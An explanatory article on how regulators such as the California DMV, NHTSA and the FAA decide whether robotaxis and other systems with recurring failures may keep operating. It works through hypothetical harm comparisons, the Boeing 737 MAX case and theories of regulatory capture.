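# How regulators decide to let risky AI deployments continue after known failures

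## What can a regulator do when a deployed AI system keeps failing?

Government agencies decide whether companies may run driverless taxis on public roads, sell diagnostic software to hospitals, or keep offering a product that has hurt people. Once an AI system is in use, the responsible agency may learn that the system keeps failing in the same way. A *recurring failure* is a kind of fault that happens again after the regulator and the operator know about it. It differs from an ordinary accident because, from the second or third time onwards, someone has chosen to let the system keep running.

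The vehicles in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software, so a fault in one is usually a fault in all of them. A single update can fix the fault across the fleet overnight, or appear to. An agency deciding whether to let the fleet keep operating can therefore nearly always persuade itself, sometimes correctly, that the next version will be better.

Most of the direct evidence on how agencies handle AI systems that keep failing comes from the United States, much of it from California. Other countries divide regulatory work differently.

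### The agencies

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless vehicles may use the state's public roads, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether an operator may charge passengers to ride in them. Because of this split, one agency may decline to consider a complaint about matters the other regulates. In the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), commission staff approved a larger service area for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. San Diego's public transit operator had protested that stalled vehicles could block its buses and trolleys, citing a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco. The staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road and that they could not consider the protest.

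At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles and can order manufacturers to recall defective ones. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and publishes recommendations but cannot enforce them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs before sale and reviews many medical devices, including AI software. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. No federal statute requires developers to get CAISI's approval before releasing a model.

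### From no action to revocation

In a hypothetical case, a company runs 400 driverless delivery vans in a city. The vans handle traffic lights and pedestrians well but do not reliably recognise a crossing guard holding up a stop sign outside a school. In March, three vans fail to stop for guards, though nobody is hurt. The company sends out a software update, but the same failure happens twice more in May.

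The agency could take no action, on the grounds that five incidents in hundreds of thousands of trips are too few to act on.

A regulator can ask the company for information. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which also defines terms for deployed vehicles, gives the department two ways to do this: a preliminary information notice for a first account of an incident, and a request for information for the details. The vehicles keep driving while the company writes its answer, but under the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department may suspend the company's permit if the company does not respond on time.

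The company could fix the fault voluntarily, perhaps after the agency raises it informally. It might write a second update, or keep its vans away from schools for a month. In November 2026, for example, after its cars had entered a construction closure on a California freeway, Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets too, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A voluntary fix is quick, but it leaves the company to judge when the fault is fixed.

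A *recall* is a formal declaration that a product has a safety defect, which the maker must then fix. Software is usually fixed with an update, so a recalled vehicle may stay on the road throughout.

Next comes an *operational restriction*, an order that limits where, when or how many systems may run without ending the permit. The DMV can cut the size of a fleet or its hours, or require a human test driver on board. It can also shrink the *operational design domain*, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which an automated vehicle may drive. For the vans, the obvious order keeps them off the streets around schools when children arrive and leave. (The DMV acquired this middle option with its 2026 permit rules. Its earlier powers, it wrote in the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), allowed only a complete halt.)

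*Suspension* takes a permit away temporarily and *revocation* permanently, at least in name. Under the California DMV rules, a company gets out of either by satisfying the department that it has dealt with the deficiencies. Both do happen. Cruise, once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, has lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a paper by the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

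Under every response short of suspension, some vans keep delivering parcels, and even a suspension can leave part of a fleet running. An open federal recall of the driving software allows the DMV to immediately suspend only the vehicles under that recall, and does not require it to do so. When a regulator chooses not to use a power it has against a firm it knows to be failing, economists and lawyers call it *forbearance*.

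How much an agency does is therefore a poor measure of how severe its response is. It can send letters, hold meetings, get the company to issue an update and oversee a recall without changing the number of vans on the road.

### Who has to prove what

How easily an agency can reach for the stronger responses depends a great deal on whether the company needed permission in the first place.

In California, a manufacturer may not deploy driverless vehicles until the DMV has approved its application. For an ordinary passenger vehicle, the manufacturer must certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads and describe its *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV approves the application only once the manufacturer's testing has satisfied it on that point. The manufacturer then receives a *conditional permit*, which allows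 it to operate subject to stated limits, reports or later proof, and which the regulator can narrow or withdraw. The manufacturer must apply again to drive on a new type of road or in a new area, or to raise the vehicle's top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

But once a company has a California deployment permit, the burden of proof shifts to the department. The permit has no expiry date and remains valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. A company whose vehicles begin to fail can therefore keep operating without proving anything new, unless the department finds a ground for acting. This means that even a permit system favours continuation when a recurring failure comes to light. If the department does act, the burden returns to the company, which must show that it has fixed the problem before the department lifts the order.

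For cars in general, by contrast, American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and sell them without asking NHTSA, which looks for defects afterwards. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the agency first makes an initial decision that a safety defect exists, tells the manufacturer and publishes a notice. The manufacturer, and anyone else with an interest, may then dispute that decision. The agency may make a final decision only after hearing them, and if it still finds a defect, it must order the manufacturer to notify owners and provide a remedy.

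A manufacturer can challenge the order in court. The D.C. Circuit explained in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a case about failing wheels, that the manufacturer then gets a new trial of the whole question, in which the government must prove a safety-related defect. During the lawsuit, the agency may order the manufacturer to send owners a provisional notice, but this leaves the vehicles on the road. The U.S. Code requires the notice to mention that the manufacturer contests the decision.

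The government only has to show a "significant" number of failures, which courts have read to mean any number that is more than trivial. Once it does, the manufacturer must rebut the presumption of a defect, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987). The government does not need to know why the part fails. Five missed crossing guards might well be enough to begin a case. Time is probably the larger obstacle, since a manufacturer can keep selling while it contests every stage.

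Delay also matters under the permit system, where it can help either the company or the regulator. Under the ordinary procedure, the California DMV gives 30 days' notice before a suspension, revocation or restriction. If the company asks for a hearing within ten days and the department has not reached a decision by the date the order takes effect, the department must put the order on hold, and the vans keep running. Under the emergency procedure, the order takes effect immediately. The company can get a hearing within 21 days of asking, but the vans stay parked while it waits.

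### "Unreasonable risk" and "imminent hazard"

The two phrases that carry most of the weight in these decisions are both elastic.

*Unreasonable risk* is NHTSA's test for whether a defect is serious enough to require a recall. The DMV uses it to decide whether to grant a permit and as one of its grounds for taking one away, and deliberately aligned its wording with the federal standard. The term implies that some risk is reasonable. When NHTSA (2016) explained how it would apply the test to self-driving vehicles, it accepted that manufacturers need not build machines that "never fail". It gave no permissible failure rate but listed factors it considers, such as which component is involved, how likely and how frequent the hazard is, how badly it could hurt someone, and whether engineers know the cause. NHTSA may weigh these factors differently from case to case.

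The court decisions that NHTSA relies on give it plenty of room to be strict. The test is the harm a defect is likely to do, so the agency need not wait for an injury. Usually it must expect a "non-negligible" number of future crashes or injuries. If the hazard is grave enough, as with the carburetors that caused engine fires in the leading case, even an "exceedingly small" number is sufficient, and the manufacturer cannot avoid a defect finding by showing that the number is falling. A software fault whose cause engineers understand is a defect even if the software has never failed on the road.

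Under the law, an official could justify acting against the delivery vans because the potential victims are children and the first fix did not hold. An official could also justify waiting, because the failure rate is low, no one has been injured and the company is evidently making an effort. Statutes alone therefore explain little about which failures agencies tolerate.

The California DMV can act without the usual notice when there is an *imminent hazard*, which it defines as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood that a severe injury may occur unless operations stop or shrink before an investigation can finish. The test is mainly about whether the public can safely wait while the department finds out more. Because "substantial likelihood" and "may" are both imprecise, officials have to decide how probable an injury must be.

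On November 11, 2026, the department applied the test to Waymo and barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure six days earlier, and another had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, according to the Associated Press. It continued to operate on surface streets. The department based its decision on the presence of workers in the construction zones and on the repetition of incidents. Its spokesman told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. Near misses can therefore count as an imminent hazard, at least after a remedy has failed. The definition doesn't specify how many near misses it takes, or whether a first batch could ever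 be enough.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator with this much discretion can make two kinds of error. It can let a system operate when stopping or restricting it would have done less harm (*wrongful continuation*), or stop a system when letting it operate would have done less harm (*wrongful withdrawal*). Both definitions compare the decision with what would have happened otherwise, a comparison people overlook after an accident.

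Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers covering the vans' routes would cause 12 injury crashes a year. The vans cause 9, of which 3 come from the crossing-guard fault. Taking the vans off the road altogether would raise the total to 12, a wrongful withdrawal. Now suppose that a quarter of the driving falls in school hours and that crashes unrelated to the fault are spread evenly over the day. If human drivers took over during school hours only, they would cause 3 crashes and the vans would cause 4.5 in the rest of the day, for a total of 7.5. Letting the vans run all day is then a wrongful continuation, even though they are safer overall than the drivers they replaced. An agency that considered only a full stop or no stop would miss the best option, and a company that quoted only its overall safety record would contribute to that mistake.

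In real cases nobody has the numbers in this form, and wrongly letting a system continue is easier to notice than wrongly stopping it. If a system that should have been stopped hurts someone, the victim can often be identified. The family knows what happened, reporters can find the earlier incidents in the agency's files, and legislators can ask why officials who knew of the fault let it continue. If a human driver injures someone because the safer van was off the road, neither the injured person nor anyone else has reason to connect the injury with the agency's decision.

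When a regulator wrongly withdraws a service, the company notices immediately because it loses revenue. It can also afford to argue that a withdrawal was wrong, even when it wasn't. People who want the service notice too. When Waymo applied to expand in 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission at first received two protests and 29 letters of support, including ones from Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California. A blind passenger knows what they would lose if the service were cancelled. But people whom the service would save from being hit by a drunk driver can't write in, so they depend on an organisation happening to take an interest.

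## When is it reasonable to let a system with known failures keep operating?

It is reasonable to let a system with known failures keep operating if the evidence the regulator has, or could readily get, indicates that this will do less harm than restricting or withdrawing it. The harm from restricting or withdrawing it includes accidents caused by whatever people would use instead. A later injury, or years without one, doesn't show whether the decision was reasonable, because outcomes also depend on luck.

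### Continue, restrict or withdraw

In an invented example, a robotaxi fleet has 20 injury crashes over 100 million miles, where human drivers would have had 100. Five million of those miles are on freeways, where the fleet has 8 of its crashes and human drivers would have had 4.

| Decision | Crashes on other roads | Crashes on freeways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the fleet continue | 12 | 8 | 20 |
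| Keep it off freeways | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Withdraw it entirely | 96 | 4 | 100 |

As with the delivery vans, a restriction does the least harm. The first two rows differ only in the freeway column, because the 12 crashes elsewhere happen either way. The fleet's overall record of 80% fewer crashes than human drivers is therefore a strong reason not to withdraw it, but doesn't support leaving it on the freeway.

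The table assumes that human drivers take over exactly the miles the fleet gives up. Some passengers would instead take a bus or stay at home, but this hardly matters for full withdrawal, because about four-fifths of the driving would have to disappear before withdrawal did as little harm as continuing.

The effect of a freeway restriction depends heavily on what passengers do next, so a regulator that orders one needs to find that out. If the robotaxis keep their passengers and drive 7 million miles on ordinary streets instead of 5 million on freeways, they have about one extra crash there at their usual rate, and the total number of crashes drops to about 13. But if passengers give up on the robotaxi for the whole trip, and every freeway mile came with a mile of ordinary street, human drivers also take over 5 million street miles that the robotaxis used to drive very safely. The total is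 then about 20, and the restriction prevents no crashes.

Eight crashes is also a small number. If the fleet were just as safe as human drivers on freeways, with a true average of 4, chance alone would produce 8 or more about one time in twenty. The regulator could wait for firmer evidence, but that evidence would consist of more crashes. Freeway crashes also tend to be severe, and a broken wrist counts the same as a death in a tally of injury crashes. All this favours restricting early. If the suspicion later proves wrong, the order will have reduced revenue and convenience but, with like-for-like replacement, caused no extra injuries.

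### What continued use can teach

A system that keeps operating also produces information about itself. Economists have worked out how much extra risk that information can justify.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is either good or bad for society, when nobody knows which. Before approval, the firm pays for tests, and everyone uses the results to revise their estimate of the probability that the product is good. After approval, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, but a bad product harms the public in the meantime. The best policy sets three cut-offs for the probability that the product is good. Before approval, the firm should abandon the product below the lowest cut-off and introduce it above the highest. A product already in use should be withdrawn below the middle one.

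Evidence too weak to justify putting a product on the market can therefore be enough to justify keeping it there. This gives some support to arrangements like California's, under which a company must satisfy the DMV to get a permit but not to keep it.

How far below break-even should a regulator let the evidence fall? Let *B* be the yearly benefit if the product is good, *H* the yearly harm if it is bad, and *p* the probability that it is good. A regulator that expected to learn nothing more would withdraw the product once the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), fell below *H*/*B*. Solving the model's equations for the withdrawal point gives a lower figure:

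*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*H*/*B*) × (1 − 1/λ), where λ = ½ (1 + √(1 + 4*r*/*m*))

The rate at which the regulator discounts the future is *r*, and *m* measures how quickly the evidence separates good products from bad ones. Suppose the harm is three times the benefit. With no learning, the regulator should withdraw the product once it is less than 75% sure that the product is good. The cut-off falls to 67% with slow learning (*r*/*m* = 6) and to 50% with faster learning (*r*/*m* = 0.75). Faster learning justifies more tolerance because the regulator accepts the risk for a shorter time before it knows whether the product is good.

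Much of the model's case for letting a system continue depends on the assumption that withdrawal is final and ends all learning, so the result is less reassuring than it may seem. A regulator that can suspend a permit, study the vehicles' logs and lift the suspension a month later gives up much less by stopping. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses the opposite situation, in which the regulator learns about an activity only once it is under way and undoing it is costly, as with separating two merged companies. A parked robotaxi can return to service the next morning, although any injuries it has caused can't be undone.

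A regulator can also often get the information with less risk. The hypothetical fleet could keep driving on freeways with a test driver and no passengers, and the company would still learn most of what it needs to know about the fault.

Information is useful only if it could change the decision. If no plausible number of further failures would lead an agency to stop a system, the agency cannot justify keeping it running by pointing to what it will learn. One check is whether the agency said in advance what result would make it stop the system.

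The model also covers the firm's incentives, which differ from the public's. Left alone, the firm would introduce its product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same amount whether the product is good or bad. The regulator can respond by requiring tests before approval, ordering withdrawal, or imposing *liability*, which makes the firm pay for the harm.

The best mix of approval standards, withdrawal standards and liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If these outside benefits are large, as with a vaccine, the firm has too little reason to spend money on testing, so the regulator should promise to be lenient about both approval and withdrawal, and shield the firm from lawsuits. If the outside benefits are small, the firm has too much reason to press on. The regulator should then keep both standards at the level that is best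 for society and rely on liability to discourage the firm. Robotaxis probably fall in between, since safer driving also benefits pedestrians, who don't pay fares.

In the model behind this result, the regulator commits to leniency before the firm begins testing, which encourages the firm to test. Leniency that an agency improvises after a failure can't encourage testing, except perhaps by reassuring other firms. An agency could still quote the result to defend almost any decision to continue. The model also assumes that the firm and the regulator see the same evidence and that the regulator cares only about the public's welfare. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that industry can capture specialised regulators, but leave the problem to later work.

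### How strong is the case against withdrawal?

The best-known argument for tolerating imperfect automated vehicles dates from 2017, when very few cars drove without a person at the wheel. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tried to estimate the harm from waiting for better vehicles. They compared allowing the vehicles once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

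Researchers simulated road deaths with early and delayed introduction of autonomous vehicles in 500 scenarios, which differed in when the vehicles arrived, how fast people adopted them and how fast the technology improved. Over 30 years, delaying never saved lives. At best, the number of deaths was about the same, and at worst the delay led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early introduction also led to fewer deaths over 15 years in nearly all conditions.

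Part of the reason is that vehicles improve sooner when they are on the road, as RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains. This is again the value of learning, but for a whole technology. But Kalra and Groves compared introduction dates that could be years apart. Taking one company's cars off one type of road for two months does not delay a technology by years, so their totals are of very little help in deciding whether to take that step.

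Waymo, at least, has largely moved past the choice that Kalra and Groves modelled. In September 2026 the company announced that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over 271 million driverless miles. That exceeds the 75% threshold, although Kalra and Groves counted deaths rather than injury crashes.

Waymo computed the figure itself by comparing its cars' injury crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over an equivalent distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reported the difference as 841 crashes. Together with the 82% reduction, this implies roughly 185 crashes for Waymo and 1,025 for human drivers. The human figure is less certain because it is an estimate, and Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*,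 cautioned that the results depend on the method. But even if Waymo had overestimated the human figure by a factor of two, its cars would still have had about 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, published an independent comparison of Waymo and human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated vehicles than for human drivers.

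Still, Waymo does much better in both comparisons. If a regulator withdrew its whole service because of a fault that had caused a handful of incidents, injuries would probably increase.

### What an average can hide

The same evidence is much weaker support for leaving a particular fault uncorrected. The insurers' institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). If results differ this much between cities, they could easily differ more between kinds of road, or between an ordinary afternoon and a lane closure at night. A dangerous situation that makes up a thousandth of all driving will hardly affect the average. The California DMV's freeway order against Waymo concerned a fault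 of this kind, so the company's overall record was mostly irrelevant.

A good past record is also less reassuring for software than for people. A human driver's mistakes are mostly independent of everyone else's, but a bad update can make a whole fleet worse at once, and most of the miles in the company's statistics will have been driven before that update.

Suppose the invented fleet drives its 100 million miles in a year and gets an update every month. Each update has a 1% chance of containing a fault that causes 200 injury crashes before anyone stops it. This risk raises the expected yearly total from 20 injury crashes to 44. Yet in nearly nine years out of ten, no update would contain such a fault, and the fleet would have its usual 20 crashes. Nobody could tell from a few years of good results whether the risk existed, so a regulator needs to know how a company tests its updates and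 how quickly it can undo one, as well as how often its cars have crashed.

The people at risk may also not be the people who benefit. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, while a road worker behind a row of cones has chosen nothing. Imagine that the service prevents 80 injuries a year to passengers and other motorists but causes three extra injuries to road workers. Adding up the injuries gives a clear answer, but the road workers could reasonably reply that nobody asked them. (On Waymo's figures, people outside the car do well on the whole. Loupia reports that the gap between its cars and human drivers is larger for pedestrians and cyclists.)

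When driverless vehicles bring an overall benefit but put road workers at greater risk, a regulator can give more weight to risks that people didn't accept, or refuse to let any group end up worse off than it was with human drivers. Often the regulator can avoid the conflict, because an order that keeps the vehicles away from road works protects the workers and preserves nearly all of the benefit. The conflict is serious only when nobody can separate the dangerous situations from the rest.

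### The Boeing 737 MAX

Henry and colleagues describe American aircraft regulation as lenient. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers certify much of their own work and rarely grounds a plane. The Boeing 737 MAX case involved conventional flight-control software, not AI, but it is a hard test of the argument for letting a system with known failures keep operating, because the FAA quantified the risk and let the aircraft keep flying.

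On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta. The model had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one wrong reading could trigger it. The pilot could correct this with a switch, but MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and every 737 MAX had the same design.

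By its own account, the FAA (2020) made a preliminary risk assessment on November 5 and decided that it had to act urgently. Two days later it issued an emergency directive requiring crews to use a revised procedure if the horizontal stabilizer, the part of the tail that MCAS moved, started moving on its own. The aircraft kept flying under this interim measure, and the agency also told Boeing to change the software.

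On December 3 the FAA completed a fuller estimate. The agency predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths without a software fix, even with the directive in force, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic majority wrote. The estimate assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a 30-year lifetime.

Other accounts agree on the size of the risk. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the exact figures as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general also put the number of crashes at about 15. The committee says the FAA expected the fix in July 2019, while American Machinist gives April 12.

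The committee accused the FAA of gambling with the public's safety by not grounding the aircraft. But the estimate of fifteen crashes assumed 30 years of flying without a fix, which nobody was proposing. The decision turned on the risk until the fix arrived, which was fairly small on the FAA's assumptions. About 350 aircraft flying for seven months make roughly 200 aircraft-years, out of 144,000 over the life of the whole fleet. If the crashes are spread evenly, the estimate implies about 0.02 crashes before July 2019, or about a one in fifty chance of a crash.

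The FAA's estimate put the chance of a crash at one in fifty and assumed about 190 deaths per crash, so letting the aircraft keep flying meant about four expected deaths. Grounding it would have cost the airlines and Boeing a great deal of money, but most passengers could eventually have flown on other aircraft without the fault, and very few people would have died as a result. Waymo's situation is the reverse, because the replacement is more dangerous. If the regulator counts only deaths and injuries, grounding was the better choice even on the FAA's own figures. Any defence of the FAA's decision has to give substantial weight to the money and the disruption.

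One also has to believe the estimate, which assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS went wrong. If one in ten failed, the same calculation would put the chance of a crash before July at about one in five.

There was little evidence for the figure of one in 100. FAA guidance expects pilots to react within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told reporters that he had chosen such a number for a different aircraft problem by asking several FAA pilots. Their answers varied wildly, and he settled on one in 100.

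The FAA could also have checked its estimate against what had just happened. Boeing had delivered roughly 240 of the aircraft by the time of the Lion Air crash. Even if all of them had been flying since the start of 2017, the estimated rate implied less than a one-in-twenty chance of any crash by then. The agency could fairly answer that the Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS, whereas pilots now had a warning and a procedure, but then almost the entire case for letting the aircraft keep flying depended on the warning working.

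The risk grew over the winter because Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the Lion Air crash and March, bringing the fleet to 387. In November, a Boeing official told an American pilots' union that the fix might take "six weeks-ish". In February, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". He later told its staff that he didn't know the details of the December estimate.

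On March 10, 2019, a 737 MAX operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. This crash and the Lion Air 737 MAX crash in October 2018 killed 346 people in total.

The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after satellite data and wreckage had linked the two accidents. During those three days, some of its engineers in Seattle recommended grounding. One engineer's rough estimate suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to an FAA official cited in MarketBeat's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023). The engineer never finished the analysis because detailed flight data wasn't available. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* describes the episode more kindly, as a delay to get better data rather than a decision to override the engineers. Either way, passengers faced the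 same risk. At the rate in the engineer's estimate, the chance of another accident during the three-day wait was about 1.4%, not far below what the December estimate implied for seven months.

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to use both angle-of-attack sensors, to activate only once each time they showed the nose too high, and to leave the pilots enough control to recover. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. The second crash no doubt made everyone more thorough, but the date of the fix was still one of the weakest assumptions in the earlier decision to let the aircraft keep flying. If a fix takes three times as long as promised, the total risk before it arrives is at least three times as high, and higher if the fleet is growing.

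The FAA's decision to let the 737 MAX keep flying turned out to be wrong, and it looks hard to defend even on what the agency knew in December 2018. Every 737 MAX had the same fault, the FAA was relying on an untested assumption about pilots, and the aircraft that would have replaced the MAX were safer. The FAA could also have done more than issue a warning without grounding the fleet. It could have stopped new aircraft from entering service until the fix was ready, or required pilots to practise the failure in a simulator before flying again. Boeing itself recommended such training for all 737 MAX pilots in January 2020.

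## Does tolerance of failures show that industry has captured the regulator?

Tolerance of failures does not by itself show capture. *Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry, by its own action, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Letting a failing system continue nearly always benefits the company that runs it, whatever the regulator's reasons. The FAA's decision to keep the 737 MAX flying suited Boeing, but it would have suited Boeing just as well if the officials had simply trusted a bad estimate.

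The more often an uncaptured regulator would make the same lenient decision, the weaker that decision is as evidence of capture. Suppose, for illustration, that one regulator in five is captured, and that captured regulators let a failing system continue 95% of the time. If other regulators do so 70% of the time, because the system is often safer than its likely replacement, then a decision to let it continue raises the probability of capture only from 20% to 25%. If other regulators do so just 10% of the time, the probability rises to about 70%. Nobody can therefore infer much about why an agency tolerated a failure without first comparing the harms of keeping the system with those of replacing it, to judge whether tolerating the failure was reasonable.

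### Why a few firms can outweigh the public

The economic theory of capture goes back to a 1971 article by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Stigler argued that an industry can want regulation, and that industries generally get the government's powers to prohibit, compel, tax and subsidise used in their favour.

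Industries that capture their regulators can do so because they are better organised than the public. Stigler took this idea from Mancur Olson, who studied why small groups find it easier than large ones to act together (ProMarket, 2021). If keeping a robotaxi fleet off certain roads would cost its operator $40 million, and each of the city's four million residents would pay $20 to avoid the risk of leaving it there, the residents have $80 million at stake, twice as much as the company. But the company will readily spend $2 million on lawyers and lobbyists, while hardly any residents will give up an afternoon for a hearing to avoid a risk they value at $20.

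Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, turned this into a question of balance in 1976. In his model, an official sets a regulated price *p* to get as much political support *S* as possible. Support rises with the industry's profit *π* and falls as consumers pay more. The official raises the price until

(∂*S*/∂*π*) × (d*π*/d*p*) = −∂*S*/∂*p*

The left side is the support gained from the extra profit that a slightly higher price brings, and the right side is the support lost among consumers. The industry usually gets only part of what it wants, because giving it everything would lose too many votes.

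The same reasoning, applied to the risk from a failing system instead of the price, suggests that officials will tolerate failures until further tolerance loses them more support than it wins. A widely reported accident makes voters care much more about the risk, so tolerance should drop sharply afterwards even if the system is no more dangerous than before.

Most of the early work on capture concerned rules that raise prices or keep competitors out. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review distinguishes the narrow sense of capture, in which a regulated monopoly manipulates its own regulator, from the broad sense, which covers any influence of special interests on state action. A company whose AI system keeps failing usually wants weaker enforcement instead. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call it *corrosive capture* when firms get enforcement or rules weakened below what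 the law intended or the public interest requires. They also think capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, regulation does less good than it could but still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, so an agency might be too lenient with robotaxis and still be worth having.

### How influence reaches an agency

An official may be lenient toward an industry in the hope of working for it later. The best statistical evidence on this comes from patents, where examiners make thousands of fairly similar decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) compared American patent examiners' decisions with their later careers and found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that went on to hire them. Much of the leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The resulting patents were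 of lower quality, judging by citations.

These patterns are hard to explain as examiners simply joining firms whose work they admired. But the size of the effect may not carry over to robotaxis, because utility commissioners vote in public alongside colleagues, whereas patent examiners review applications one at a time with little publicity. Strict enforcement can also make an official more employable, since companies will pay for someone who knows how a tough regulator thinks.

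The agency may depend on the company for data and expertise. If the delivery vans from the earlier example missed five crossing guards, the operator could describe two incidents as sensor faults and three as mapping errors. The agency might then see two small problems instead of one recurring failure. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. In nine of the interviews, experts identified companies' control over information as an important channel of influence, and one expert described "stonewalling or slow-walking" in response to government inquiries.

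*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Philip Wallach's review of Carpenter and Moss's book, discusses Nolan McCarty's formal model of agencies' reliance on the firms they regulate. When policy is complex enough, firms can in effect dictate the terms of their own regulation, and legislators may even prefer an agency that sympathises with the firms. Wallach doubts the assumption that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. That doubt is particularly strong for AI systems, because a developer may not know why its own software failed. An agency relying on that developer would then be lenient because neither of them understood the failure.

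Officials may also come to see things as the industry does. James Kwak calls this *cultural capture*, and attributes it to identification with people in the industry, deference to high-status executives, and reluctance to disagree with people they see regularly. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, described something similar in 1892, when he advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that as the commission aged, it would be more inclined to "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have often quoted as evidence of capture, shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

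Finally, a company can put pressure on the politicians who appoint the regulators and set their budgets. Industry employed 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. But this pressure is difficult to separate from ordinary democratic control. In Carpenter and Moss's book, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer examined American mine safety, where critics blamed capture for lax enforcement between accidents. They found that the agency's attitude changed with the political climate and was friendlier to mine owners under Republican administrations. They called this "conditional forbearance", and argued that voters had approved it by electing a pro-business government. The distinction between industry pressure and democratic control matters less, however, if the mine owners funded the election campaign.

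### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

- a *defeasible* account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

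Evidence that industry had a motive to influence a regulator, or benefited from its decisions, is not enough to show capture. The economist Roger Noll, quoted by Carpenter and Moss, observed that regulation always redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some.

The public interest is hard to define. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested the laws Congress has passed as one possible measure. This helps when a statute gives a clear instruction, but much less when it uses a phrase as vague as "unreasonable risk". For a failing AI system, the comparison of harms is probably a better measure, since critics can at least dispute the numbers.

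Even corruption at an agency may not prove that industry has captured it. There were documented cases of bribery and excessive gifts at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Yet Christopher Carrigan argued, in the same book, that although some staff behaved disgracefully, the agency's preference for energy production over other goals reflected a broad public consensus.

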